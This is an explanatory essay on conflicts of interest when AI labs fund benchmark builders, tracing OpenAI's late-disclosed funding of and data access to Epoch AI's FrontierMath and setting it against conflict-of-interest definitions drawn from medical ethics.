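# Conflicts of interest when AI labs fund the organisations that build their benchmarks, and how such funding should be disclosed

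## Benchmarks, the groups that build them and the ways AI labs pay

AI labs are companies that train and sell advanced AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They often pay outside organisations to write, run or correct the tests that others use to judge their models. The lab has a commercial interest in the score, and the organisation has an interest in keeping a paying client. This is a conflict of interest, a situation in which a second interest, such as income, could sway a professional judgement. A conflict can exist even if nobody has cheated. The disputes are mostly about how big the risk is and what the sponsor (whoever pays, in money or in kind) and the recipient owe to the people who rely on the result.

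A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to measure and compare AI models. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 100 critical studies, describes a test dataset that pairs each question with the desired answer, and a metric that turns the model's right and wrong answers into a single score. Companies make these scores central to their marketing when they release a model. Benchmarks also help determine which general-purpose models count as posing systemic risk under the EU's AI Act.

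### How a score comes about

One example of a benchmark is FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the nonprofit Epoch AI. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the model receives each problem with standard instructions. It can reason at length and run code, and it must submit a short program that returns the answer. It may use up to a million tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write), but must submit once it reaches 660,000. Its score is the share of problems it answers correctly, and a missing answer counts as wrong.

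The current version has 338 problems, 43 of them in the hardest group, Tier 4. Epoch AI has published twelve of the problems and scores models on the rest. That leaves 41 private problems in Tier 4, so one extra solution raises a model's Tier 4 score by about 2.4 percentage points. With sets this small, even a few bad questions matter. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed another 12, which together made up 42% of the benchmark.

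A benchmark works only if the model has not already seen the answers. Models learn from large amounts of text, much of it from the web, so a question published with its answer can easily end up in the training data. This is called contamination, and it means the score partly measures memory.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports an unusually blatant case of benchmark leakage. Researchers gave four public models a few solved examples and one test question, then let them keep writing. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base answered a question from HumanEval, a coding benchmark, and then wrote out the next four problems in order with their reference solutions, including a typo from the original. It reproduced 96% of HumanEval this way. Its score on the benchmark was 100, but fell to 3.66 when the researchers marked every leaked problem wrong. Across 20 benchmarks, the same correction moved the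 model from first of the four to last. The 3.66 is a lower bound on its skill, since it could presumably have solved some of the leaked problems without having memorised them.

*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports a controlled experiment that shows how much contamination can raise scores. It compares copies of one small model with different training. The copy trained on 15,000 clean examples averaged 42.5% on six benchmarks. Another copy trained on slightly fewer examples, including three full repetitions of the six benchmarks with their answers, and averaged 53.3%. A third, trained on 1.2 million clean examples, averaged 61.2%. Contamination therefore produced more than half of the gain that came from using eighty times as much clean data.

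The usual defence is a held-out set, meaning questions or answers that the builder withholds from a lab so that its models are tested on material they have not seen. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) compared models' scores on GSM8K, a public benchmark of grade-school arithmetic problems, with their scores on 1,205 unpublished problems of the same kind, commissioned from human writers. A model that can do the arithmetic should do about as well on both sets. The worst-affected models scored 8% lower on the new problems.

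Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Benchmarking is Broken* that private benchmarks reduce contamination but give the curator sole control over access, updates and scoring. Outsiders cannot inspect the questions and have to trust whoever wrote them, so it matters who pays the writer.

### Who builds benchmarks, and what they cost

A benchmark builder is an organisation that writes and maintains a benchmark, whether or not it also runs the tests. An evaluator is an outside organisation that tests a lab's models or safety practices and reports on them. Epoch AI does both jobs.

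AI labs build some benchmarks themselves, such as OpenAI's GDPval, which covers work tasks from 44 occupations. Universities build them too. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2026), from Stanford and the University of São Paulo, set out to cover every occupation in the US government's classification. Nonprofits and companies sometimes share the work, as with *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which came from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI. A group of mathematicians that includes the Fields medallist Martin Hairer wrote its own challenge, partly to push back on the idea that AI has "solved" mathematics (Harvard Gazette, 2026). Governments are also becoming involved. The EU's AI Act expects two of its advisory bodies to contribute to benchmarks, and the UK's AI Security Institute has run tests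 of AI agents with millions of steps, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026).

Most of the money goes to people who know enough to write hard questions. Wan and colleagues estimate that the GDPval questions cost more than $500,000 to produce, or at least about $380 a task for 44 occupations with 30 tasks each. They produced their own questions for under $1,000, largely with AI, but concede that GDPval has better data because its tasks are closer to the work people deliver in their jobs and harder for frontier models.

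Research-level mathematics problems cost even more. According to Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI*, Epoch AI offered $7,500 for each Tier 4 problem that OpenAI's o4-mini model could not solve. At that rate, the 50 problems in the original Tier 4 would have cost $375,000 in rewards alone. The problem writers signed an agreement to communicate only over the messaging app Signal, in case an AI model scanned their email and learned the problems. Because progress was slow, Epoch AI brought thirty mathematicians to Berkeley for a weekend in 2025, where they produced ten usable questions.

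Running the tests also costs money. One large comparison of AI agents, which ran nine models on nine benchmarks, cost about $40,000, according to Hugging Face's article. A single run of one of those benchmarks, GAIA, can cost $2,829 with a frontier model.

Labs have several reasons to pay for benchmarks. They need hard tests to see whether their training is working, and high scores help sell their products. Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing power to get a high score on ARC-AGI, another well-known benchmark, so paying for a new benchmark is not extravagant by comparison. Labs also want results that people believe. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI argues that outside assessment protects it against blind spots and "self-confirmation", and builds trust. An outside score is more useful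 to a lab than its own because readers assume that the tester is independent, but payment puts that assumption in doubt.

### The forms that support takes

A sponsor can gain the most rights over a benchmark by commissioning it. OpenAI paid Epoch AI to write 300 problems that form the core of FrontierMath. Under the terms in Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI owns all 300 and can see the solutions to all but 50 held-out problems. Epoch AI may test any company's models on the set and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reported that, for this later set, OpenAI had 28 of the 48 unpublished problems with their solutions and Epoch AI held back the other 20. The public learned of OpenAI's role late, and a dispute followed.

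When a grant pays for a benchmark, the organisation that builds it normally owns it. For example, Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy, gave a grant for the pilot of FrontierMath: Open Problems, a collection of unsolved mathematics problems. Epoch AI built the benchmark and is its sole owner.

Labs can still buy access to each open problem's verifier, a program that checks whether a proposed solution is right. Epoch AI sells this access to anyone and promises in its *FrontierMath* announcement to offer uniform terms and no exclusivity. Buyers must tell Epoch AI and the mathematician who contributed the problem whenever a verifier accepts a solution. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, OpenAI was the only buyer by the time the full benchmark launched in July 2026.

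Fees for running tests are a separate issue, because an evaluator that owns its methods outright may still depend on the client. OpenAI says that it offers compensation to all its outside assessors, that some decline it, and that payment never depends on the results. Making payment independent of results rules out the most direct financial incentive to favour the client, but assessors could still be influenced by the hope of being hired again.

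AI labs can also provide support in kind, such as free model use, computing power, staff time and early access. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their systems, has accepted no funding from AI companies, but it uses what it calls "significant free tokens" for evaluations, research and engineering. Labs normally charge by the token, and one run of one benchmark can cost a few thousand dollars.

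Investments can give a benchmark organisation a financial interest in AI labs even when no lab pays it for a test. Epoch AI invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, within a diversified portfolio, because gains would give it more to spend in the scenarios where its work matters most. These holdings also mean that it benefits financially when the industry it measures does well. A company that ranks models has a similar financial interest if it also sells the labs other products or services.

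Donors who own part of a lab also create an indirect tie, meaning a link to the lab through a third party. Lab employees are the obvious group, since their pay usually includes shares. METR's founder once wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to gifts from individual lab employees, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts stayed below half of its funding. METR can no longer accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies, or donations made at their direction.

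### Epoch AI's list of funders

Epoch AI publishes a list of its funders, which includes most of these forms of funding. It itemises about $50 million in gifts since 2022, about 96% of it from Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic funder known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy. For general support, Coefficient Giving gave $6.9 million in April 2023, $4.1 million in April 2024, $8.5 million in April 2025 and $22.7 million in October 2026. It also gave $2.7 million in March 2026 for a public tracker of data centres and $600,000 in July 2026 for computing. The next largest donors, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the investor Jaan Tallinn, gave roughly $600,000 each.

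The labs appear under a different heading, "Collaborations and consultations".

| Lab | Year | Work for which Epoch AI lists the lab |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024/25 | Developing the FrontierMath benchmark |
| OpenAI | 2026 | FrontierMath data audit |
| OpenAI | 2026 | FrontierMath: Open Problems verifier |
| Google DeepMind | 2024/25 | Joint report |
| Google DeepMind | 2025 | Model evaluations |
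| Google DeepMind | 2026 | Evaluating its "AI co-mathematician" on FrontierMath |
| xAI | 2025 | Model evaluations |
| Anthropic | 2024 | Small pilot for a new benchmark |

The list gives no amounts for these contracts. Epoch AI says that it reinvests any profit, mainly in its public research, and that it aims to charge at least what industry consultants charge, so the work is probably not cheap. But a reader cannot work out whether labs supply 2% of its income or 20%. Even the overall share would not show how far a particular benchmark depends on a lab, because a nonprofit can live almost entirely on philanthropy and still need a lab's money for one benchmark. FrontierMath looks like such a case. The only philanthropic gift listed with both FrontierMath's name and an amount is $70,000 from Coefficient Giving, in March 2025, for improvements.

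That gift was only just large enough to be listed, because Epoch AI leaves out donations below $70,000. It may also omit contracts below $30,000 "for simplicity". Nat Friedman, a technology investor, paid for the first pilot of FrontierMath, as Epoch AI disclosed in a footnote elsewhere, but he is not on the list of funders, perhaps because the sum was too small. The list also has no heading for in-kind support, so it would not include free model use of the kind METR reports, whatever its value.

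## FrontierMath: a benchmark whose sponsor was named late

The first FrontierMath paper, which Epoch AI published on 7 November 2024, did not mention that OpenAI had paid for the problems. Readers first learned of OpenAI's role on 20 December, when OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had set a record on the benchmark. A month later, after a complaint on an internet forum, Epoch AI explained that OpenAI also owned the problems and had access to the answers.

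### From the first paper to the apology

Epoch AI says it approached several potential funders before settling on OpenAI, which supplied technical expertise as well as money. According to Scientific American, Epoch hired Elliot Glazer, who had just finished a doctorate in mathematics, in September 2024 to work on the benchmark. Glazer became the project's lead mathematician.

Outside mathematicians wrote problems for roughly $300 to $1,000 each, according to *Some lessons from the OpenAI-FrontierMath debacle*, a critical January 2025 post on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about risks from AI. More than 60 took part by one count and about 100 by another. They signed non-disclosure agreements covering the problems, and Epoch AI told them not to email about the problems or put them into Overleaf or Colab, online tools for writing papers and running code.

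Most contributors believed that Epoch AI would keep the questions and answers private and run all the tests itself, according to meemi, the LessWrong user who later drew attention to the funding. They had some reason to believe this because Epoch AI had promoted FrontierMath as a way to eliminate concerns about contamination, and Ars Technica had reported in November that the questions stayed unpublished so that AI companies could not train on them.

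A confidentiality clause in the contract barred Epoch AI from disclosing OpenAI's involvement without OpenAI's permission. Epoch AI says it asked for permission before the November announcement. It had not received permission by 7 November and published the paper anyway. Three more versions followed on arXiv, a public server for research papers, and none of them mentioned OpenAI.

On 20 December OpenAI reported that o3 had solved 25.2% of FrontierMath, against 2.0% for the best earlier model. OpenAI used the result in its marketing, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. On the same day Epoch AI posted a fifth version of its paper with a new sentence: "We gratefully acknowledge OpenAI for their support in creating the benchmark." meemi checked the times and found that this version went up about seven hours before OpenAI's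 livestream, but probably few people noticed a changed acknowledgement in a six-week-old paper.

The sentence was also vague. One LessWrong reader pointed out that "support" could mean many things besides money. Epoch AI has since conceded that it did not explain OpenAI's ownership or data access at that point. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, also thanked OpenAI on Twitter, but apparently nobody wrote to the mathematicians.

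In mid-January 2025 meemi, an Epoch AI contractor according to the Fortune article *'Manipulative and disgraceful'* (Meyer, 2025), wrote on LessWrong that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath and that many contributors did not know. meemi believed that even some of the paper's named authors were unaware. meemi also passed on a second-hand claim that OpenAI had the questions and answers and used them for validation, which means checking during development whether a model is improving. OpenAI did have the questions and answers, but it denies using them for validation.

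By 19 January Besiroglu had replied on the same forum. He admitted that Epoch AI should have been more open, confirmed that OpenAI had a large fraction of the problems and solutions, and wrote that transparency towards contributors should have been a non-negotiable part of the deal. Most of what the public knows about the contract comes from a clarifying post that Epoch AI published on 23 January.

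### The terms of the deal

OpenAI owned the 300 core problems and had the solutions to most of them. A LessWrong reader asked whether "solutions" meant full written arguments or only final answers, but Epoch AI did not specify. From full arguments, a lab could also learn how experts reason through the problems.

In January 2025, Epoch AI was still finalising the 50 held-out problems, for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. By then OpenAI had also commissioned the harder set that became Tier 4.

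OpenAI's promise not to train its models on the material was verbal, according to Besiroglu. Epoch AI did not mention the promise when it listed the terms a few days later. A LessWrong commenter told Epoch AI to get it in writing and offered an even-money bet that OpenAI would refuse. A contributing mathematician replied that a written promise would not be very reassuring either, since outsiders could not check it and people often train on test data without noticing. Another commenter thought that a binding promise would at least expose OpenAI to legal risk if a whistleblower showed that the company had broken it. That seems a good enough reason to want one, even if outsiders cannot monitor compliance.

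The promise also covered only training, and a lab can benefit from a test in other ways, such as using it to choose between versions of a model. A user named bruce, who summarised the dispute on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked what stronger terms Epoch AI had considered before it signed. Epoch AI's clarifying post did not cover this.

OpenAI and Epoch AI have not disclosed the size of the payment. A LessWrong commenter used two Epoch AI job advertisements to estimate that FrontierMath cost between $400,000 and $2 million. The low figure is based on about $100,000 for a project lead and 1,000 problems at $300 each. The high figure is based on $1,000 a problem, 60 full-time contractors for three months and 50% overheads. Since OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, not 1,000, the same method would give about $200,000 to $1.1 million. But this is a guess at the costs, and the price could have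 been higher, because Epoch AI aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants do.

### Where the accounts differ

Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Secretly Funded Benchmarking Dataset Linked To o3 Model* quotes a reply in which Besiroglu wrote that the contract "specifically prevented" Epoch AI from disclosing the funding source and OpenAI's access to the data. Days later, Epoch AI wrote that the contract had not prevented it from telling contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work.

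Both statements can be true if the clause covered OpenAI's name but not the existence of a corporate sponsor. Besiroglu's reply fits this reading, because he also said that Epoch AI had told some of the mathematicians about funding from a lab without naming it. The clause explains why contributors did not hear OpenAI's name before 20 December. But Epoch AI was responsible for not telling many of them that any AI company was paying and, as bruce noted, for apparently not contacting them after 20 December, when it was free to name OpenAI.

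People disagreed about why Epoch AI did not disclose OpenAI's funding sooner. One LessWrong commenter suspected that Epoch AI kept quiet because it knew some mathematicians would refuse to work for OpenAI. meemi was certain that some would have refused, but was less sure that the silence was a strategy. The staff who recruited mathematicians may not have attended the meetings with OpenAI, and those who knew the contract may not have thought about the recruits. No public evidence settles the question. Epoch AI did tell some contributors about lab funding, which is slight evidence against a deliberate policy of hiding it.

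The statements about the held-out set are harder to fit together.

| Date | Who | Statement about the held-out set |
|---|---|---|
| 20 December 2024 | Besiroglu, on Twitter | It had independent funding |
| 18–19 January 2025 | Besiroglu, on LessWrong | OpenAI had not seen it, and it let Epoch AI verify results independently |
| 18–19 January 2025 | Glazer, on Reddit | Epoch AI was still developing it, and OpenAI would have no prior exposure to its problems |
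| 23 January 2025 | Epoch AI, in its clarifying post | Epoch AI was finalising it, and OpenAI would own the problems and receive the questions |

On LessWrong, Besiroglu described the holdout set in the present tense, although it was not ready. Readers could easily have concluded that Epoch AI already had an independent check on o3's score, when it had none.

According to Search Engine Journal, Glazer called the coming test "airtight" and explained that Epoch AI would pick the held-out problems at random from a larger new batch. The contract did not guarantee a test that strict, because under its published terms OpenAI would get the questions. Epoch AI could still have run an airtight test by testing o3 before it handed them over, but it did not say when that would be.

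meemi noticed the contradiction about who paid. In December Besiroglu had said that the held-out set had independent funding, and in January Epoch AI wrote that OpenAI would own those problems because it had commissioned them. Normally whoever commissions the work also pays for it. The plan may have changed in between, or Besiroglu may have been wrong. The clarifying post does not address the earlier statement.

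### What people objected to

Several LessWrong commenters argued that some of the contributing mathematicians cared about AI safety and would not have taken part if they had known about OpenAI's exclusive access. One commenter guessed that these contributors had thought they were helping to build warning signs of dangerous progress. meemi also argued that many people accept less money from a nonprofit funded mostly by philanthropy than they would from OpenAI, so contributors who did not know the client may have charged too little.

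A mathematician who commented under *Some lessons from the OpenAI-FrontierMath debacle* had assumed from the beginning that the project had an industry sponsor, and that OpenAI was the obvious guess. The commenter drafted an email to withdraw but never sent it, and later thought that staying had been the right decision.

Several people did not object to the funding itself. One LessWrong commenter accepted that Epoch AI took the money and that OpenAI could see the solutions, but objected that Epoch AI had concealed this, and asked whether the data was worth the loss of trust. Another saw nothing wrong with a safety organisation taking a lab's money as long as it didn't claim otherwise.

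Another commenter came round to nearly the opposite view. They still considered the late funding disclosure fairly minor, but they thought the serious problem was that people had believed no lab could use FrontierMath to improve its models, when OpenAI could and its competitors could not. This is probably the stronger complaint for anyone who uses the scores, because a reader comparing an OpenAI model with a Google model needs to know that only OpenAI has the questions.

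Gary Marcus, a sceptic of the industry's claims, criticised OpenAI more than Epoch AI. He told Fortune that the presentation of o3 was "manipulative and disgraceful" and was meant to make OpenAI look closer to human-level AI than it was. According to Meyer, he wanted OpenAI to publish the business terms and say whether it had trained on the material directly or indirectly.

*Some lessons from the OpenAI-FrontierMath debacle* also objected that OpenAI did not break down o3's 25% score by difficulty. About a quarter of the problems were at the level of mathematics olympiads for school students, so o3 could in principle have solved only those. A reader replied that, according to Glazer, about 40% of the problems models had solved up to then came from the easiest tier, 50% from the middle one and 10% from the hardest. Glazer had also written that o3 solved problems in all three tiers. The suspicion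 was therefore wrong, but it would not have arisen if OpenAI had published the breakdown.

Jason Rute (2025), one of several people who defended Epoch AI, wrote in a chat forum for users of the proof-checking software Lean that people were being far too hard on Epoch, even though it had made "a huge mistake". Until recently, he argued, most benchmarks were public and any company could train on them. OpenAI itself had built MiniF2F, a benchmark for theorem proving, and some other common mathematics benchmarks had a lot of mistakes. This is a fair defence of FrontierMath as a test, but it doesn't excuse the secrecy, because nobody who used a public benchmark thought it was private.

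### OpenAI's answer and Romer's doubts

On 21 January OpenAI had not yet told Fortune whether it had used its access to FrontierMath when training o3. Nat McAleese, who worked at OpenAI, soon wrote that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o3, or of its predecessor o1, "at all". In the text that bruce reproduces, McAleese adds that OpenAI had not trained on anything derived from FrontierMath or aimed at it, that it had downloaded the problems long after it froze the training data, and that it had looked at o3's results only after it chose the final version of the model for the announcement.

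McAleese's claim is specific and covers validation as well as training. Outsiders cannot check it, but colleagues at OpenAI would know if it were false. The dates also make it plausible, since work on the problems had started around September and OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December. meemi accepted that the rumour about validation was wrong if McAleese was right, and thought there had been too little time for the benchmark to guide that version of o3. But McAleese's statement covered only o1 and o3, and meemi still expected OpenAI to use the problems to guide later models.

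Glazer wrote on Reddit that, in his personal opinion, the score was real, OpenAI had not trained on the dataset, and it had "no incentive to lie" about its internal results. He added that Epoch AI could not vouch for the score until it had done its own evaluation. Besiroglu also argued that labs benefit a great deal from test sets their models have not seen. A lab that trains on a test can no longer use it to tell whether its models are improving.

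In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist and Nobel laureate Paul Romer thought that Glazer was being naive. He argued that lying is rarely worthwhile in science, because a researcher who is caught loses their career. In a market where one firm may end up with nearly everything, a lie only has to work until the firm has an unbeatable lead, because customers then have nobody else to go to when the truth comes out. His argument depends on the AI market having a single winner, and on a benchmark score being important enough to help decide which firm that is. In January 2025 OpenAI already had strong competitors, so a false score that came out later could have lost it customers.

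Romer also called the held-out set an illusion. He argued that the problems are useful only if somebody can solve them, and that OpenAI, which would have the questions, could hire mathematicians to work out the answers, or even hire the people who wrote the problems for Epoch AI. He compared OpenAI to a rich pupil who gets the exam questions early and can pay for help, while everyone else sees them on the day.

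OpenAI could easily have afforded the solutions. At the $300 to $1,000 that Epoch AI paid for each problem, 50 solutions would have cost $15,000 to $50,000, although solving someone else's research problem may cost more than writing one's own. Secrecy would have been harder, since several mathematicians would have had to keep quiet. Romer gives no evidence that OpenAI did any of this, but his argument shows that a set whose questions the sponsor can read depends on the sponsor's restraint, and so gives much less protection than Glazer had promised.

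His prediction that OpenAI would not let Glazer carry out an independent assessment of o3 fared worse, since Epoch AI later tested o3 itself. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* discusses why its results differed from OpenAI's and mentions that Epoch AI had no part in OpenAI's run, which may have used an earlier set of 180 problems. For Tier 4, Epoch AI also adopted a stronger kind of held-out set, withholding both the questions and the answers for 20 problems from OpenAI, so Romer's objection does not apply to those 20.

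### Epoch AI's promises and its notices today

In its clarifying post, Epoch AI promised to make information about industry funding and data access available to all future contributors before they take part. It also promised to tell the public about sponsorship and data access without being asked, and said it was contacting the FrontierMath mathematicians individually. It did not promise to disclose how much a sponsor pays.

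LessWrong users immediately asked about another benchmark Epoch AI was developing, for AI models that operate a computer. Someone from Epoch AI answered that Epoch AI intended to be more open with collaborators this time, but that it was too early in the project for major public disclosures. The same person guessed that the benchmark would stay private and under Epoch AI's control "to the extent this is feasible", but stressed that they were not making a commitment on Epoch AI's behalf.

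Epoch AI's later disclosures are much better than the one in December 2024. When it tested xAI's model Grok 4 in 2025, it stated next to the result that xAI had paid for the evaluation and provided computing credits, that there was no non-disclosure agreement, and that it publishes all results however well the model does. On its *Funders* page, Epoch AI now commits to disclose any research sponsorship and data access agreements with industry.

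The FrontierMath notices vary in detail. The benchmark's landing page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, has the line "This project is supported by OpenAI." This is hardly more informative than the acknowledgement of December 2024, since "supported" still leaves out payment, ownership and access. Epoch AI was more specific on the results page, where it stated in November 2026 that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath and had exclusive access to a subset of it, and linked to a conflict of interest statement.

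Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, a post about an OpenAI model's result, gives the most detailed disclosure. OpenAI had all 290 unpublished problems in Tiers 1–3 and the solutions to 237 of them, plus 28 of the 48 unpublished Tier 4 problems with their solutions. Altogether it had 94% of the unpublished problems and the solutions to 78%. "A subset" is accurate, but few readers of the results page would guess that it was so large.

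## What counts as a conflict of interest

People complained that Epoch AI had kept OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath from readers and contributors, that OpenAI might have used the problems in development, and that a company with an interest in the scores was paying for the test. Only the last complaint describes a conflict of interest, which would have existed even if Epoch AI had disclosed the funding in its first paper and OpenAI had never opened the files.

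### The standard definition

The usual definition of a conflict of interest comes from medicine, where companies pay for research on their own products. In *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (1993), the political philosopher Dennis Thompson defined a conflict as a set of conditions in which judgement about a primary interest "tends to be unduly influenced by a secondary interest" (quoted in Spevick, *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research*, 2003).

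In a 2009 report by the US Institute of Medicine, the chapter *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* defines a conflict as "a set of circumstances that creates a risk" of undue influence on someone's professional judgement or actions. *The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine* (Thompson, 2009) also requires that people reasonably believe the risk is substantial, which excludes ties so slight that no sensible person would worry about them.

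The primary interest is the purpose of the professional activity. For a medical researcher it is valid results, and for a benchmark builder it is a score that reflects what a model can do. The secondary interest is usually money, but it can also be promotion, recognition or a wish to help friends. These are normal things to want, and a nonprofit has to pay its staff. They become a problem when they outweigh the primary interest in a decision.

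Conflict-of-interest rules concentrate on money because it is easier to measure than ambition. The National Academies add that drug companies exert influence mainly through money, since they can't award scientific prizes. AI labs can also exert influence by choosing who tests a model before its release and by featuring a benchmark in a launch announcement, which brings it attention its builder would struggle to get alone. A definition that covered only payments would miss both.

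Saying that someone has a conflict of interest describes their situation and does not accuse them of anything. Some medical institutions still prefer softer phrases such as "relationships with industry", which the National Academies think obscure the risk. Epoch AI's list of funders also uses a soft phrase for the labs, "Collaborations and consultations", although its FrontierMath results page links to a conflict of interest statement.

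### Bias, misconduct, contamination and error

Bias is a lean in the results. A conflict of interest can cause it, but so can a problem writer's taste, and a builder with a conflict can still produce a fair test. If a builder deliberately dropped the problems that its sponsor's model failed, that would be misconduct. Thompson treats such a case as a different kind of offence, and the National Academies add that it calls for quite different procedures. Some people call a conflict "potential" until it does harm. McCoy and Emanuel reject this, arguing that the conflict exists as soon as the second interest could bias the judgement. *B – Potential COI* (2017), from the science editors' association EASE, summarises their medical journal article.

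Contamination and honest errors can both occur without a sponsor. Epoch AI had to correct or remove 42% of FrontierMath in 2026, and people can make mistakes in research-level mathematics without any bad motive. But someone has to decide which problems are faulty, and a secondary interest could influence that decision.

The National Academies also distinguish a conflict of obligation, in which two legitimate duties conflict. Epoch AI faced something like this in autumn 2024, when it had promised OpenAI confidentiality but also had a duty to tell the mathematicians who would see their work. Such duties can be hard to rank, but Epoch AI took on the duty of confidentiality by signing a contract for money, so the conflict of interest came first.

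A conflict of interest can belong to one person or to a whole organisation. GovAI, an AI policy research group, faced a personal conflict when the chair of its advisory board, Allan Dafoe, also led long-term AI strategy and governance at DeepMind. GovAI asked people with moderate or strong conflicts to withdraw from the affected decisions, and asked those with strong conflicts not to offer opinions either. For the organisation as a whole, it had a separate rule against accepting donations from for-profit companies.

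An individual with a conflict can withdraw and let someone else take over, but that doesn't work when the conflict comes from the organisation's own contract, since everyone's salary may depend on it. The National Academies consider payments to an individual more worrying than payments to an institution that oversees how the money is spent. That makes sense for a large university, but in a nonprofit with a few dozen staff, the people who negotiate with a lab may also decide how to present the lab's results, so paying the institution is less reassuring.

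### The argument in four steps

The case that a sponsored benchmark involves a conflict of interest rests on four claims.

1. The lab gains if some scores come out rather than others.
2. The builder gains if the lab is pleased, because the lab may pay again.
3. The builder makes choices that affect the scores, or how people read them.
4. Other people rely on those choices and cannot easily check them.

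If all four claims are true, the wish for another contract might influence the builder's choices. That risk is the conflict of interest, even if nobody acts on it. *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* makes the claim about reliance central. All researchers have interests, including careers and favourite topics, but conflicts of interest are a problem for people who make expert judgements on behalf of others.

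#### What the lab gains

Labs advertise their benchmark scores, so they clearly care about them, but they don't always want the highest possible score. OpenAI's 25% on FrontierMath was impressive because no earlier model had scored above 2%. A lab can gain from sponsoring a test that today's models do badly on, as long as its next model does well.

Two people at Epoch AI gave reasons to think this interest was harmless. Glazer saw "no incentive to lie", and Besiroglu pointed out that labs need uncontaminated tests.

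Glazer did not say why there was no incentive. Romer assumes he meant that liars usually get caught and that the damage to their reputation outweighs the gain. He thinks this was once true in most of business as well as in science. When everybody shuns known liars, even people willing to lie mostly tell the truth, because that is the easiest way to look honest. Romer thinks technology firms have escaped this pressure, because they only need a lie to be believed until they have won their market.

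Glazer's point is still a reason to doubt that OpenAI invented a score, because OpenAI still had strong competitors and its own staff could have exposed it. But "no incentive" is too strong, since OpenAI had an incentive to exaggerate, even if it probably had stronger incentives not to. Glazer's point also applies only to lies, and a lab can choose which results to announce, and under what settings, without saying anything false.

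Besiroglu was right that a lab needs clean tests, but it could keep a private set for its researchers and still want a flattering result on the public benchmark that customers read about. Even if the data is clean, a builder could choose topics or time limits that suit its sponsor. His argument gives reason to think deliberate contamination is less likely, but it does little to address the wider concern about conflicts of interest.

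Some medical writers have wanted to replace "conflict of interest" with "confluence of interest", which implies that the two interests point the same way. The Incidental Economist's *‘Confluence of Interest’ policies?* argues that the new term makes the same mistake as the old one, by assuming that the interests align rather than diverge. It argues for keeping conflict as the default, partly because lawyers and public officials routinely face the same scrutiny. That seems right for benchmarks too. Besiroglu may well have described OpenAI's interests correctly, but outsiders had no way to tell.

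Romer proves more than the four-step argument needs. The argument requires only that the lab prefer some scores to others, not that it be willing to lie. Neither Glazer nor Besiroglu denied that the lab has such a preference.

#### What the builder gains

After the first 300 problems, OpenAI went back to Epoch AI several times, for Tier 4, a data audit and access to a verifier, so Epoch's hope of further work was realistic.

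Glazer's argument about reputation, as Romer reconstructs it, works better for the builder than for the lab. A lab sells models and can survive an embarrassing score. A benchmark builder has little else to offer if people stop trusting its tests, and if Epoch AI rigged one, it would probably lose the philanthropists who provide most of its money. That is a strong reason not to cheat, but a weaker reason to avoid small favours that nobody would notice. Three months after the FrontierMath dispute, Epoch AI's main funder, Coefficient Giving, made a larger grant than it had the year before, and it made a much larger one in 2026. The funder may have been right to forgive Epoch AI, which had apologised and whose lapse concerned disclosure rather than a false score, but the penalty for anything short of fraud still seems mild.

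A builder can also depend on a lab without taking its money. METR accepts no funding from AI companies, yet its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) openly acknowledges that METR's need for good relations with them had an influence. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to internal models and information. In return, METR let any company withdraw silently before approving the use of its non-public information. It also set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. One reader commented that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. METR stands by its conclusions, and the companies had no right to approve the final report.

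Most benchmark builders are freer than this because they can test a released model without permission. The exception is a builder that wants to publish results on launch day, because it needs access beforehand.

#### What the builder can influence

The lead researcher on a medical trial decides which patients to admit, which outcomes to count and how to analyse them. The National Academies think this freedom is one of the factors that make undue influence more likely, and that standard methods reduce it.

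Grading involves less human judgement in FrontierMath and many similar benchmarks than in trials, because a program marks the answers. But people still choose the problems, limit how much a model may write, and decide which faulty questions to drop and what to publish about a result. In a set as small as Tier 4, dropping even one problem noticeably changes the score.

The builder also influences which subjects are tested. Thompson observes that peer review is better at checking particular results than the overall direction of research. A lab that pays only for tests of things its models do well could shape how the public sees AI without anyone altering a score.

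#### Why not just look at the results?

People accused of a conflict often ask others to judge their work instead of their finances. Thompson replies that most of those affected can't judge the work, and that experts may find the fault only after the damage is done. Investigating someone's motives is also intrusive, and usually futile, as people don't always know their own. *Justifying conflicts of interest in medical journals* states that readers cannot know whether money influenced a researcher.

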